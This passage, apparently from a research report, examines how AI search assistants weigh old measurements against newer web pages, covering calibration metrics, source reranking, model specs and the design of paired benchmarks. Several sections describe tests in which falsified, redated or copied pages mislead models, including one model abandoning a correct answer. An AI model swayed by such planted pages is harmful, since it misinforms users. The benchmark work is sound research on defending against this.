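| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

The instruction to check lowered all six models' trust in valid statistics. The researchers call the result of prompting blanket skepticism, which seems a little too strong. When the prompt listed the exact checks, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. But an assistant reading an unfamiliar page would not have that list of flaws to look for.

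These results differ from those of Wan and colleagues, who found that extra information and references did not make a passage more convincing. The newer models may respond more to descriptions of methods. The tasks were also very different, since Wan and colleagues used web passages on yes-or-no questions and the other study used short messages with numerical estimates.

### Grading the evidence behind a claim

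A model could resist impressive statistics if it could reliably tell how strong the evidence was. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open-weight models for this ability, using 20,611 medical claims whose evidence was graded from high to very low on a scale similar to GRADE's. Each model read a claim and stated a grade. The study also tested whether a classifier could predict the grade from the model's internal activity.

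The models' stated grades were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. The classifier was right about 47% of the time. Always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, because nearly half the claims had that grade.

A fairer measure is how often the classifier ranks a claim with a given grade above a claim without it. Guessing would give 50%, and the typical result was 71.8%, so some information about the grade was present.

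Most of that information was in the claims' wording. A classifier that saw only the text of the claims, without a language model, scored 78.9%, and adding the model's internal activity did not improve the score. When the researcher trained the classifier that used internal activity on two grading systems and tested it on a third, it scored 52%, so it had probably learned how particular sources phrase their claims.

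The test also made it hard for models to state the correct grade. About 96% of the claims came from a database of trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score compared with the others in the database, which nobody could work out from a single sentence. The results are a good reason to distrust a grade that a model gives after reading only the claim, but they don't show how well a model would grade a full paper.

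The signal may still help a person decide which claims to check first. A classifier that flagged weakly supported claims scored 69.2% on the same kind of measure, though a plain text classifier would do about as well.

### What AI search engines cite

An assistant can only weigh the pages that its search returns. Mahe Chen, Kaiwen Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, compared a search-enabled GPT model with Google on consumer questions such as which smartphones are best. The GPT model relied much more on third-party pages, meaning news, review and comparison sites, and less on brands' own sites and social media. The table gives the third-party share in the United States:

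| Topic | AI search | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 81.9% | 45.1% |
| Consumer electronics | 92.1% | about 52% |
| Software | 72.7% | 45.4% |

This pattern offers only limited protection against promotional sources, because it does not hold everywhere and because a third-party site can earn commission on the products it reviews. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) analyzed 158,099 answers from three services, mostly to questions about home internet. On the home internet questions, Gemini gave 83% of its citations to third-party sites, but ChatGPT gave 64% to the providers' own sites. Some questions were about customer support and equipment, for which a provider's site is a natural source. The study also used small versions of the models behind these services.

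ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. Among pages of the same website, how often and how high a page appeared in those searches explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the page's own features explained 2.8%. Much of the advice that consultants sell about page layout made no clear difference within a website. Pages whose wording matched users' questions did get more citations, similar to the earlier finding about relevance.

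The order of the sources also affected ChatGPT's model. When the researchers shuffled them, the model cited the same source in 60% of answers if that source came first and 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

A user's plain question may match a recent web page much better than a technical abstract, so an old paper may never reach the model.

Some of the pages that reach a language model may have no human author. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined citations from four AI search services on politics, health and the environment. All four services cited some pages that a detection tool classed as AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be correct. The larger concern is that AI makes it very easy to publish one unsupported number on many pages in different words.

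### Adding a reliability score to retrieval

Search software could take a source's standing into account before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple rule:

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

The reliability values were set by hand, including 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The test had 120 health documents and ten questions, with five documents returned for each question.

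Relevant documents rose from 24 to 36 of the 50 results. Misleading documents fell only from 16 to 14, and they became more common on two of the ten questions. The rise in relevant documents is a little odd, because the researchers defined relevance by topic, and a reliability score contains no information about topic. Most of the relevant documents in this collection probably came from the highly rated types.

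The rule would help with the seasickness tablet. Suppose the 1985 trial has a similarity of 0.8 and the manufacturer's page 0.5, as in the earlier example of re-ranking by date. The researchers gave sources of unknown type a reliability of 0.35, which could apply to the manufacturer's page. The scores are then

trial: 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

product page: 0.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.18

The date-based rule put the product page first, while this rule puts the trial well ahead.

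The rule would do less well with nicotine, because it scores the type of source and not the evidence behind a particular number. A government page giving the 60-milligram dose would have a reliability of 0.90, and Mayer's paper 0.95, so the wrong figure would be almost as prominent as the better one. A blog post that explained Mayer's findings correctly would need 1.8 times the government page's similarity to get the same score.

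The rule also depends on correct labels. Most of the misleading documents were honestly labelled as user-written or AI-generated, which made them easier to suppress. The researchers also tried false labels that suggested a better source, and the rule suppressed those documents less effectively. A promotional article in a predatory journal could probably get the top score without any false label, because the journal may describe itself as peer-reviewed.

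*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates each source's reliability score from user feedback. This could work well for facts that users can check, such as opening hours, but very few users would notice that a half-life was 1% too long.

### An old paper with a plain number

No study here tests an old, sound figure against a new page full of statistics, but the chat experiment suggests what might happen. Suppose the tablet's manufacturer rewrites its page to read "90.0% effective (95% confidence interval 89.9% to 90.1%)", based on the same survey of 50 customers. The assistant's search also finds the 1985 trial, but returns only a one-sentence report that the tablet halved the risk of seasickness.

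The trial is much better evidence, but it is presented here as almost a bare number, and bare numbers had the least influence on the models in the chat. The page has a recent date and a precise interval, and several shops may have copied it. Many models would probably shift toward the page's figure, although the journal's name might keep some from doing so.

Much of the trial's disadvantage comes from what the search left out, so the assistant should open the paper and put its method and results beside the page's. In the experiment, describing a sound method strongly increased a source's influence, and here the extra influence would be deserved. The half-life of uranium-238 likewise looks much stronger with its uncertainty and a note about the enriched sample than as "4.468 billion years" in a table.

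The page's statistics need a separate check, preferably before the model sees the other sources, because models found flaws more reliably that way. The check can be simple. In a survey of 50 people, one answer changes the result by two percentage points, so an interval only 0.2 points wide must be wrong. A correct interval would run from about 82% to 98%. If the manufacturer had published that interval, the page would pass this check, but the survey would still lack a comparison group.

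## Stating the answer and how sure the model is

After weighing its sources, an assistant has to tell the user the answer and how far to rely on it. Even if it chooses the better figure, it can mislead the user by sounding certain of a disputed number or doubtful of a settled one. Researchers test for this by having a model state its confidence in each answer, then comparing its stated confidence with how often the answers are right.

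### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups, and take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each:

gap = |share of the group's answers that are right − the group's average confidence|

The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. All ten belong to one group, so the error is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. If the model had given all ten at 60% confidence, the error would be 0.

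The *Brier score* looks at each answer separately. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. At 60% confidence it is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Lower is better, and no other single confidence would give these ten answers a score below 0.24.

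A model's confidence levels can be perfectly calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model assigns 60% to each of ten answers and six are right, the user can't tell which six to believe. A second model might assign 80% to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. Both models have a calibration error of 0, but the second has a better Brier score (0.20 rather than 0.24), and a user with little time would know to check its 40% answers first.

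Researchers often measure this ability with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always says 60% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second model scores 0.71.

Ten answers are far too few for a test, because a model that is right 60% of the time on average will get exactly six out of ten right in only about a quarter of such tests.

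### Confidence when sources conflict

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured calibration in four small open-weight models that answered questions using three retrieved Wikipedia passages. The average calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method, and they treat anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. The error was around 0.2 on one of the four question sets but always above 0.55 on another.

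To find out why, the team gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two invented passages supporting a wrong answer. The contradiction made calibration much worse, but the models' average confidence hardly changed. They seem to have picked one answer and stated it about as firmly as if nothing had contradicted it.

Passages that didn't help answer the question raised the models' average confidence, even when the passages were completely irrelevant. An assistant that reads a long page of search results may therefore sound surer than one that reads a single good paper, without having any more evidence.

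Liu and colleagues then trained the models to follow three rules:

1. If retrieved passages contradict each other, answer from memory, with the confidence the model would have had without any documents.
2. Ignore irrelevant passages.
3. If no passage helps, answer from memory.

To create the training examples, the researchers had each model respond to a question several times, each time judging the passages and then giving an answer and a confidence. They kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and applied the rules, then chose those whose confidence came closest to the outcome. About 2,000 examples were enough to lower the average calibration error from 0.41 to 0.30 and raise the average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Putting the rules in the prompt without any training lowered the error only to 0.35. An error of 0.30 is still unsatisfactory by the researchers' own standard.

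### Should a model fall back on memory?

The first rule is questionable for scientific figures. Liu and colleagues justify it by arguing that a model can't reliably determine which of the conflicting passages is correct. That was probably true in their experiment, where another model wrote the false passages on request. They also found that the rule improved calibration in that experiment.

But real sources often differ in ways that a reader can check. Suppose a search returns the 2012 paper that gave samarium-146 a half-life of 68 million years, together with the 2023 notice retracting it. Because the two documents conflict, a model following the rule would answer from memory and ignore the retraction notice, which settles the matter. If most of its training text on the subject dates from before the retraction, its memory may well contain the 68 million figure.

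With nicotine, the model would probably return to the 60-milligram dose whenever Mayer's paper contradicted a safety sheet.

A better rule would treat the model's memory as one more source, with no date or citation. When sources conflict, the model should first look for a reason to prefer one, such as a retraction, a later evaluation or a described method. If it finds none, it should become less confident. Under Liu's rule, the model returns to the confidence it had before it read anything, even though serious disagreement between good sources is a reason for doubt.

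### Confidence that follows the evidence

A model's confidence should also change when the evidence does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with one document and 10% with another. If it reports 50% confidence in both cases, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence is 40 points too low with the first document and 40 points too high with the second.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) shows that the squared error of a model's confidence splits into the error in its average confidence for each question and the error from failing to follow changes in the evidence for that question. In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.4², or 0.16. Ordinary calibration does not limit the second part.

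In work from October 2026, they trained models to reduce both. They took medical cases and multi-step questions and made several versions of each, with different parts of the evidence missing. A model answered every version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target. The researchers then asked the model to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and calculated

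confidence = P(answer now) / (P(answer now) + P(seek more))

from the probabilities that the model gave to the two choices. Training adjusted the model until this confidence matched the target. The table compares it with the number that the untrained model gave when asked how likely it was to answer correctly:

| Model and questions | Brier score: stated number | Brier score: trained | AUROC: stated number | AUROC: trained |
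|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, hospital cases | 0.131 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| Kimi K2.6, exam cases | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.650 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K2.6, multi-step questions | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.724 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, hospital cases | 0.112 | 0.080 | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, exam cases | 0.174 | 0.091 | 0.772 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, multi-step questions | 0.203 | 0.092 | 0.682 | 0.830 |

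These Brier scores compare confidence with a success rate over ten attempts instead of with a single right or wrong answer. That makes them lower than ordinary Brier scores, so they can't be compared with the 0.33 in the earlier example.

Some of the multi-step questions needed three paragraphs, each leading to the next. Given only the first two, the model succeeded 6% of the time, but its confidence was 71% before training and 16% after. Before training, its confidence rose with every useful paragraph, even if the question still couldn't be answered.

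In one medical case, a newborn's X-ray suggested a blocked bowel, but only a biopsy could identify the disease. Before training, the model was at least 96% confident with or without the biopsy. After training, it was 51% confident with the X-ray alone and 97% confident once the biopsy was added.

The evidence in these tests was incomplete or irrelevant, but not false, so the study doesn't show what would happen when a weak page contradicts a sound measurement. Such a page should hardly change the model's confidence, whereas a retraction notice should change it a great deal. Li's team and Liu's team both used open-weight models because they needed to train them. The leading closed models may be better or worse calibrated.

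### From a number to a word

Few people who ask about a half-life want a percentage with the answer. Words such as "probably" are more natural, but readers differ on how much confidence they express. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore describe a sentence's confidence as a spread of values. They used three language models as stand-ins for readers and compared the models' ratings with people's.

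Their method, published in May 2026, starts by measuring how consistent a model is. The model answers a question 20 times, and software groups the answers by meaning. If 18 of them agree, the raw confidence is 90%. A correction learned from earlier questions then adjusts this number:

log-odds of corrected confidence = w × log-odds of raw confidence + b

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for 90%. If earlier results gave w = 0.5 and b = −0.7, the corrected log-odds would be 0.5 × 2.20 − 0.7 = 0.40, or a probability of about 60%. The software then looks up phrases that readers take to mean about 60%, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

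The team tested this on five open-weight models and three sets of questions. The calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the set. When they learned the correction from one set and applied it to another, the error fell by 30% to 62%. The method also worked better than telling a model to hedge. A general instruction to hedge doesn't give the model a way to measure which answers need it. Prompts to check statistics had a similar weakness when they lowered trust in valid and invalid statistics alike.

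Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when a model has learned a mistake thoroughly. A model that gives 60 milligrams in all 20 answers about nicotine would get a raw confidence of 100%, and the correction would lower that only by the amount that suits an average question. For a widely copied old figure, the assistant needs to look at the evidence as well as the consistency of its answers.

### What the answer should contain

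A full answer should start with the figure, because many people will read no further. It should then include when the figure was measured, whether anyone has confirmed it, what the newer source claims, and why that claim does or does not change the answer.

The published uncertainty of a figure is different from the chance that the figure is wrong altogether, as Libby's half-life for carbon-14 showed. An assistant can quote the published uncertainty with the figure, but it should state its own doubts separately, preferably with reasons.

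Here is an answer that keeps the old figure:

> The half-life of uranium-238 is about 4.468 billion years. This comes from a 1971 measurement that specialists recommended after reviewing the data in 2005, and a different method gave a consistent preliminary result in 2018. The page you found gives 4.51 billion years but doesn't explain the measurement. Experiments in 1941 and 1955 also produced 4.51, but the reviewers set those results aside because of the experiments' method. I would keep using 4.468.

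The next one replaces the old figure, even though the new one comes from a study with an interested sponsor:

A 28-gram handful of whole almonds provides about 130 kilocalories. Labels usually list about 170, a figure calculated with general calorie factors that date from around 1900. In a 2012 study, researchers measured how much energy 18 adults absorbed from almonds and got 129 kilocalories per handful. An almond trade group helped pay for the study, and much the same team did the follow-up, so an independent check would be useful. For almond butter, the label's figure is about right.

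Sometimes the honest answer is that nobody knows yet:

> Researchers haven't settled the half-life of samarium-146. A 2024 measurement gave 92.0 ± 2.6 million years, another recent one gave 85.8 million, and an older value is 103 million. A calculation from November 2026 gives 75.1 million, but that is theory and lies below all three measurements. The 68 million figure shouldn't be used, because its authors retracted it in 2023. If you are dating a rock, you can try both 86 and 103 million to see whether your conclusion changes.

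The samarium answer is still useful because it rules out one number, gives a range, and suggests how to find out whether the dispute matters for the user's purpose. "Sources differ on this" would also have been accurate, but the user would have had to work those things out alone.

### When to leave the newer claim out

The uranium answer discusses the weak page because the user had found it. If the page had turned up only in the assistant's own search, the answer's first two sentences would have been enough.

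A newer claim deserves no mention if it has no evidence behind it, doesn't change the answer, doesn't affect safety, and is unlikely to reach the user some other way. In the earlier Bayes calculation, a page making such a claim left confidence in the old figure almost unchanged. Mentioning the claim would make the answer longer and could make experts seem divided.

If any of those conditions fails, a sentence is usually worth including. A wrong number that is widespread online needs a short correction, because the user will probably see it and wonder which number to believe.

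OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, supports this approach. It classes deliberately withholding information as misleading if the information would materially change the user's understanding. It also says the assistant should omit details that are both uncertain and inessential. By these standards, the assistant should mention a retraction but leave out an unsupported half-life from an obscure page.

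### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking discourages hedging everything, since a hedge makes a right answer less useful. But how sure an assistant must be before it drops the hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, which the ranking does not specify.

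Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −3 points. These values are invented. If the chance of being right is p, the expected scores are

confident answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

hedged answer: 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

A hedged answer beats no answer when the answer is more than 67% likely to be right, and a confident answer beats a hedged one above 80%. If a confident mistake could injure someone and loses 10 points instead of 3, the second threshold rises to about 95%. The calculation depends on the model's calibration. A model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time would answer confidently under the 3-point penalty, when it should have given no answer.

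OpenAI likewise says the assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. If a parent asks about the lethal dose of nicotine because a child has just swallowed some, the assistant should first tell them to contact a poison center. Mayer's higher figure is a rough estimate for adults and should not reassure the parent.

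The assistant should express its doubts in ordinary language and use percentages or confidence intervals only if someone asks for them. It should give uncertain numbers as round figures or ranges. If someone asks how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, it may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127".

One of the document's examples resembles the choice between an old figure and a newer page. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI marks down an answer of 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as probably out of date. It approves a web-search answer that gives approximately 6,972,807 in January 2025 and credits Worldometer, a statistics website that uses United Nations data.

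Populations change, so searching for a newer figure is sensible. But the second number is 14% higher than the first, and even growth of 2% a year would have added no more than about 6% in that time. Most of the gap must come from disagreement about the starting population. A better answer would give both figures, as "about 6.1 million in the 2022 census, or about 7 million according to UN-based estimates". It would also avoid giving an estimate to all seven digits, which goes against OpenAI's own advice on round numbers.

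According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification could matter when a user quotes a number from a weak source as if it were established.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for good behavior than on separate rules. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes supplementary guidelines for specific matters, including medical advice and tool use. Detailed instructions on an old drug dose or a doubtful search result would fit there. OpenAI's ranking and worked examples are easier to turn into a test, but an explanation of reasons may apply better to cases that no example covers.

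Written guidance does not guarantee behavior, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec on 87% of prompts, compared with 72% for the much older GPT-4o. Another OpenAI model did the grading.

The 87% covers everything from tone to safety, so it doesn't measure calibration on its own. The test has 596 prompts for 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three each, and most of the prompts describe simple everyday situations. A model could score well on it and still be overconfident when an old measurement and a new web page disagree.

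## Testing whether a model weighs the two well

A broad test of model behavior can easily miss cases in which an old measurement and a new page disagree, so this problem needs its own test. The hard part is choosing questions on which a crude rule, such as always taking the newest number, doesn't score well.

### Building the test

1. **Collect old figures and check their standing.** Half should still be valid and half superseded. Someone who knows the field goes through the corrections, later papers and compilations, then writes down the accepted value and the date of the check. Disputed figures, such as the half-life of samarium-146, belong in a separate set, because the right answer there is a description of the dispute.
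2. **Match them.** Each valid figure gets a superseded partner from the same field, of similar age and about as well known. The half-lives of uranium-238 and iron-60 would make a reasonable pair. The old uranium value, 4.468 billion years, still stands, while the old iron-60 value, 1.49 million, is superseded.
3. **Add a newer source to each.** In the basic version, both figures get a short page from this year that states a number without a method: 4.51 billion years for uranium and 2.62 million for iron-60. The weak page is wrong about uranium but right about iron-60, so a model that dismisses every weak source fails on iron-60.
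4. **Change one thing at a time.** Further versions of each page differ from the basic one in a single respect.

| What changes | Basic version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Date shown | This year | Ten years ago |
| Quality | A bare number | A number with a described method |
| Copies | One page | The same text on five sites |
| Sales interest | The publisher sells nothing | The publisher sells a related product |

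With 200 pairs, the basic version and four altered ones require 2,000 answers. This design can't show whether two changes, such as a recent date and many copies, reinforce each other. Testing all 16 combinations of the four changes would take 6,400 answers.

Quality is the hardest of the four to vary. If the uranium page describes a careful measurement that never took place, a model that moves toward the page's number is responding sensibly to false evidence. Invented quantities avoid this problem because the documents then contain all the evidence. For example, one version of a test could give an old melting point for a fictional alloy and a new number with no supporting evidence. The other version would support the same new number with a better measurement and an explanation of the old error.

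Designers could use the rubric in *SourceBench* (2026), which scores web sources from 1 to 5 on several criteria, to help grade the pages. They would have to leave out its criterion for factual accuracy, because otherwise a page would count as poor if its number was wrong, and the test couldn't separate a source's quality from its correctness.

### Why the questions come in pairs

On a balanced set, always choosing the old figure or always choosing the new one gets 50% of the questions right, the same as guessing. Neither rule gets both questions in a pair right.

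Suppose a model chooses the newer number with probability p, whatever the evidence. It is right about the valid figure with probability 1 − p and about the superseded one with probability p. If the two choices are independent, the share of pairs with both answers right is

p × (1 − p)

This is 0% for the two fixed rules and 25%, the maximum, for guessing. A model that favors the newer number 70% of the time gets 21%.

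*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) proves that a fixed rule can't always identify the current value if it uses only the values and their order. Suppose a program that tracks a software setting reads A, then B, then A again. Someone may have changed the setting back to A, or the program may have reread an outdated file. The rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A fair test therefore has to make the deciding evidence available, either in the documents or through a search. For uranium and iron-60, that evidence is the record of later measurements.

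### What to measure

The main score is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. It can be much lower than the share of individual questions the model answers correctly. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly could get anywhere from 60% of the pairs, if its mistakes all fall in different pairs, to 80%, if they fall two to a pair.

Two further counts show the direction of the mistakes: *unjustified switches*, where the model gives up a valid old figure for the newer number, and *missed updates*, where it keeps a superseded figure. Suppose one model makes 70 unjustified switches among 200 valid figures and misses 10 of 200 updates, while another makes 10 switches and misses 70 updates. Both are right 80% of the time, but they need opposite corrections. The designer should also ask every question without the newer page, to find out which mistakes the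 page caused.

A test is more useful if it separates missed updates by the kind of change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports that models kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, but in only 3.0% where a revision added something new. The paper also counts answers that mix old and new content. A test of figures should have a separate category for answers that average two incompatible numbers.

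Calibration needs checking separately in each cell of the design, such as valid figures with five copies of the newer page, because overconfidence in one cell can cancel underconfidence in another when the cells are pooled. A cell with 200 answers is large enough to compare average confidence with accuracy, but too small to split into ten confidence groups. Each group would have about 20 answers, so an accuracy of 80% would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

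The last measure is whether the model looked for the primary document, which software can record from its searches and the pages it opened. A model can also find the right document and still answer wrongly. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, trace such failures in three steps:

1. Check whether the search returned the evidence needed.
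2. Ask again with only the right documents. A wrong answer now means that the model can't interpret them.
3. If that answer was right, add the other search results. A wrong answer at this stage means that those pages misled the model.

Of the GPT-5.4 failures reviewed, 89% involved a problem after retrieval and 28% involved a poor search or missing evidence, with some involving both.

With 200 pairs and 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is

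1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. Comparing two versions of the test on the same pairs can reveal smaller effects than this suggests. Suppose a newer date makes a model fail 20 pairs that it previously got right and fix 6 that it got wrong, a net loss of 7 points. If the date made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would happen only about 1% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, ignores the pairs whose result didn't change.

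### Google's benchmark of conflicting search results

Existing tests cover parts of this design. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) contains 458 questions, with about nine search results each on average. Two annotators classified each set of results separately and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome.

| What the results contained | Questions | What a good answer does |
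|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers directly |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combines them |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describes the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Gives priority to the up-to-date source |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the inaccurate source |

The models, from 2024 and 2025, included the right answer about 90% of the time on questions that had one. But with an ordinary prompt, only 59% to 68% of all their responses handled the conflict in the expected way. Telling a model the type of conflict raised this share by 24 points on average. So the models could often write a suitable answer when given the type, but even the best identified it correctly only 65% of the time.

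A conflict between an old, sound figure and a newer, weak page doesn't fit this scheme well. It would most likely count as misinformation, a category with only five questions. In the two categories where one source is right and another is wrong, a model that always took the newest page could answer 62 of 67 questions correctly (93%) even if it failed all five misinformation questions. Cattan and colleagues chose their questions from sets likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't show how often each type occurs in ordinary searches.

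### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the answer into single claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The first score is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The second is the average, over all claims, of

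contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, so that answers mentioning both sides do well.

To check the labeling, the researchers assembled 2,293 claims with documents. The method correctly detected whether a conflict existed for 93% of them. The researchers then had three models write reports on 100 topics with conflicting sources. About half of the claims in the reports had sources on both sides, and instructions to hedge or to note disagreements changed that share very little.

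The measure gives every document the same weight, which is a serious problem for old figures. Suppose a search for uranium-238 returns the specialists' evaluation and four pages that copy 4.51. The second score would then be:

| Answer | Supporting | Contradicting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4.468 billion years" | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| "4.51 billion years" | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "Sources give either 4.468 or 4.51" | 5 | 0 | 0 |

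ConflictScore gives the best answer the worst score, and additional copies would make that score worse. It is more useful for the disputed figures in the separate set, where an answer should mention the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also gave four models the detected conflicts as feedback and asked them to reconsider their answers to questions about common misconceptions, which raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In one failure, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages contradicted it. When one of the models first rated the trustworthiness of its sources, accuracy rose by only another 0.16 points.

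### Do fast-changing facts reward the newest source?

Existing tests often let a model succeed by choosing the newest source. Hu and colleagues examined the dates in two earlier tests, LongSeal and HoH-QA, and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so choosing the newest document was enough to answer correctly. *FRESCO* (2026) pairs questions that seek the latest fact with passages from Wikipedia's revision history, so the newest passage on the right subject should normally be the correct choice there too.

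A test can favor newer sources by the way it defines success. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) scores a search method by whether it finds the newest relevant item, so the scores don't show whether that item is correct. A method that gave recent documents a simple bonus scored a perfect 1.00 on artificial data, where the task was little more than sorting by date, and 0.60 on more varied descriptions of software flaws.

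Repeating an old statement after a newer one can show whether a model simply trusts the latest date. Yadav tested 130 changes to software, with the old statement followed by the new one. A method that sorted the retrieved statements by date was right only 51% of the time, partly because it picked up recent statements about other subjects. When the old statements were repeated at the end, its accuracy fell to 7%. Yadav's company sells a memory product and the test used small models, but the drop is easy to understand because the repeated statements had the latest dates. The recent page that gives 4.51 for uranium likewise repeats a number from 1941.

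In October 2026 Hu and colleagues published a test that makes the newest-source rule much less successful. They took 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks and gave models fixed sets of documents. The misleading documents included newer pages that answered a slightly different question, old pages with new dates, and copies of the right page with a false answer inserted. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

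| Documents provided | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right ones | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| With redated and falsified pages as well | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's accuracy by about 6 points, and the full mixture lowered it by 27 or more. Swapping the dates of correct and misleading documents lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping their web addresses lowered it by 23.6. When GPT-5.4-mini first judged each document's relevance and reliability, its score on the full mixture rose from 43.1% to 57.6%, so the models could evidently assess sources better than their ordinary answers showed.

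This is the closest existing test to the one needed, but it has no decades-old measurement that is still right. It also has no case in which a page with a suspicious address is right, so distrusting such addresses always helps. For subjects where facts change more slowly, a designer could start from the 4,031 questions in *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026), which are labeled by how often their answers change.

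### How the test itself can go wrong

**The model may know the answer from training.** A model that remembers the figure 4.468 can get the uranium question right without weighing the sources. GPT-5.4 answered 49% of Hu's questions without searching. A model's answers without documents show which figures it already knows, so the designer can report results for those figures separately. Using invented quantities, or figures revised after the model's training ended, reduces the risk further.

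The Cochrane reviews that Vladika and colleagues collected could supply many real test items, with both changed and unchanged verdicts. But many of these reviews are probably in models' training data. The journal's name appears 144,493 times in the public training text of one model, OLMo 2. The verdicts would also have to be turned into figures, and only the 512 changed verdicts were fully checked by hand. In a sample of 100 labels from the whole collection, 8 were wrong.

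**The reference answer may be wrong.** Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, rechecked the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests and found that 24% to 64% of the reference answers no longer matched current facts. One test still gave China as the most populous country. Their search for current answers was about 90% accurate, so some of the mismatches are probably their errors. When ConflictScore's developers examined 50 apparent mistakes, they found that 28 came from faulty reference labels.

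Wrong references lower scores more in a paired test, because a model must match both references to get a pair right. If 4% of references are wrong, independently of one another, even a perfect model gets only 0.96², or about 92%, of the pairs. The designer should recheck every reference before each round of testing, including those for figures that change slowly.

**Artificial pages may be easy to spot.** Some of Hu's false pages had addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which few real promotional sites would choose. A better test starts from real pages and alters only the number or the feature under test. Right and wrong pages should have similar lengths and layouts. People should try a sample of the questions with the same documents and search tools, because a question that careful readers can't settle isn't a fair test of a model.

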